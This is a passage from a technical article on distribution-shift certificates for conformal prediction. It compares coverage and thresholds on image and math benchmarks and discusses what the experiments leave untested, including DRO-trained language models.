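|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 95% | 88% | 0.052 | 98.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 90% | 80% | 0.056 | 96.3% |
| ImageNet-C, mildest noise | 90% | 87% | 0.005 | 92.6% |
| ImageNet-C, most severe noise | 90% | 50% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| Algebra | 88% | 83.6% | 0.009 | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 88% | 76.8% | 0.059 | 95.3% |
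| GPQA-Diamond | 88% | 70.4% | 0.15 | 97.1% |

The two rebuilt image sets required a radius of at least 0.05, about five times the one in the UCI experiments, even though their creators were trying to avoid a shift. The actual divergences may be larger, because few shifts are the worst possible for their size.

Under the most severe noise, a chi-square certificate could still have a finite threshold, but a total variation certificate could not. A 40-point drop in coverage implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4, and with a 90% coverage target the threshold is finite only if that distance is below 0.1.

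Even the chi-square levels may be too high for the language model. Fayyazi and colleagues set their target five percentage points below the share of calibration questions that the model answers correctly at least once in 32 attempts. A target of 88% therefore implies a share of 93%, and the other 7% of questions score 1. If the share was still 93% at the end of training, any quantile above the 93% level is 1, and the levels for MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond would make every set trivial. A larger radius can't help when the correct answer is missing from the model's responses, but generating more responses or using a better model might.

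### What the comparisons leave out

Most of these experiments used the shifted data to set the size of the assumed shift. That is a reasonable way to show that a suitable threshold exists, but it gives little evidence of how close an analyst would get to that threshold without labels from the new distribution.

The rebuilt image sets are the best evidence on that question because Cauchois and colleagues chose the radius for them from the calibration data alone. But three pairs of datasets are too few to show how often such a rule succeeds. A stronger test would apply one rule, fixed in advance, to many natural shifts and report how far coverage was above or below the target. It should also include ordinary conformal prediction with a higher target, for example 95% instead of 90%. If that simple adjustment did as well, there would be little practical reason to use more elaborate ways of choosing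 a radius.

These experiments also do not certify a DRO-trained model alongside an ordinary one. They change only the threshold, whereas robust training could change the whole tradeoff between coverage and set size. Testing this would require training two models with the same architecture and data, calibrating them on the same examples for the same family of shifts, and comparing their set sizes at equal coverage on the shifted data.

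Fayyazi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with standard reinforcement learning and with a group DRO method, keeping the other settings the same. The DRO model answered 56.8% of test questions correctly on the first attempt and the standard model 54.8%, a difference within the noise. The researchers reported coverage only for a third model, trained with *C-GRPO*. They could have tested directly whether robust training makes a certificate more useful by calibrating the other two models on the same 200 questions and counting the answers in their prediction sets on harder subjects.
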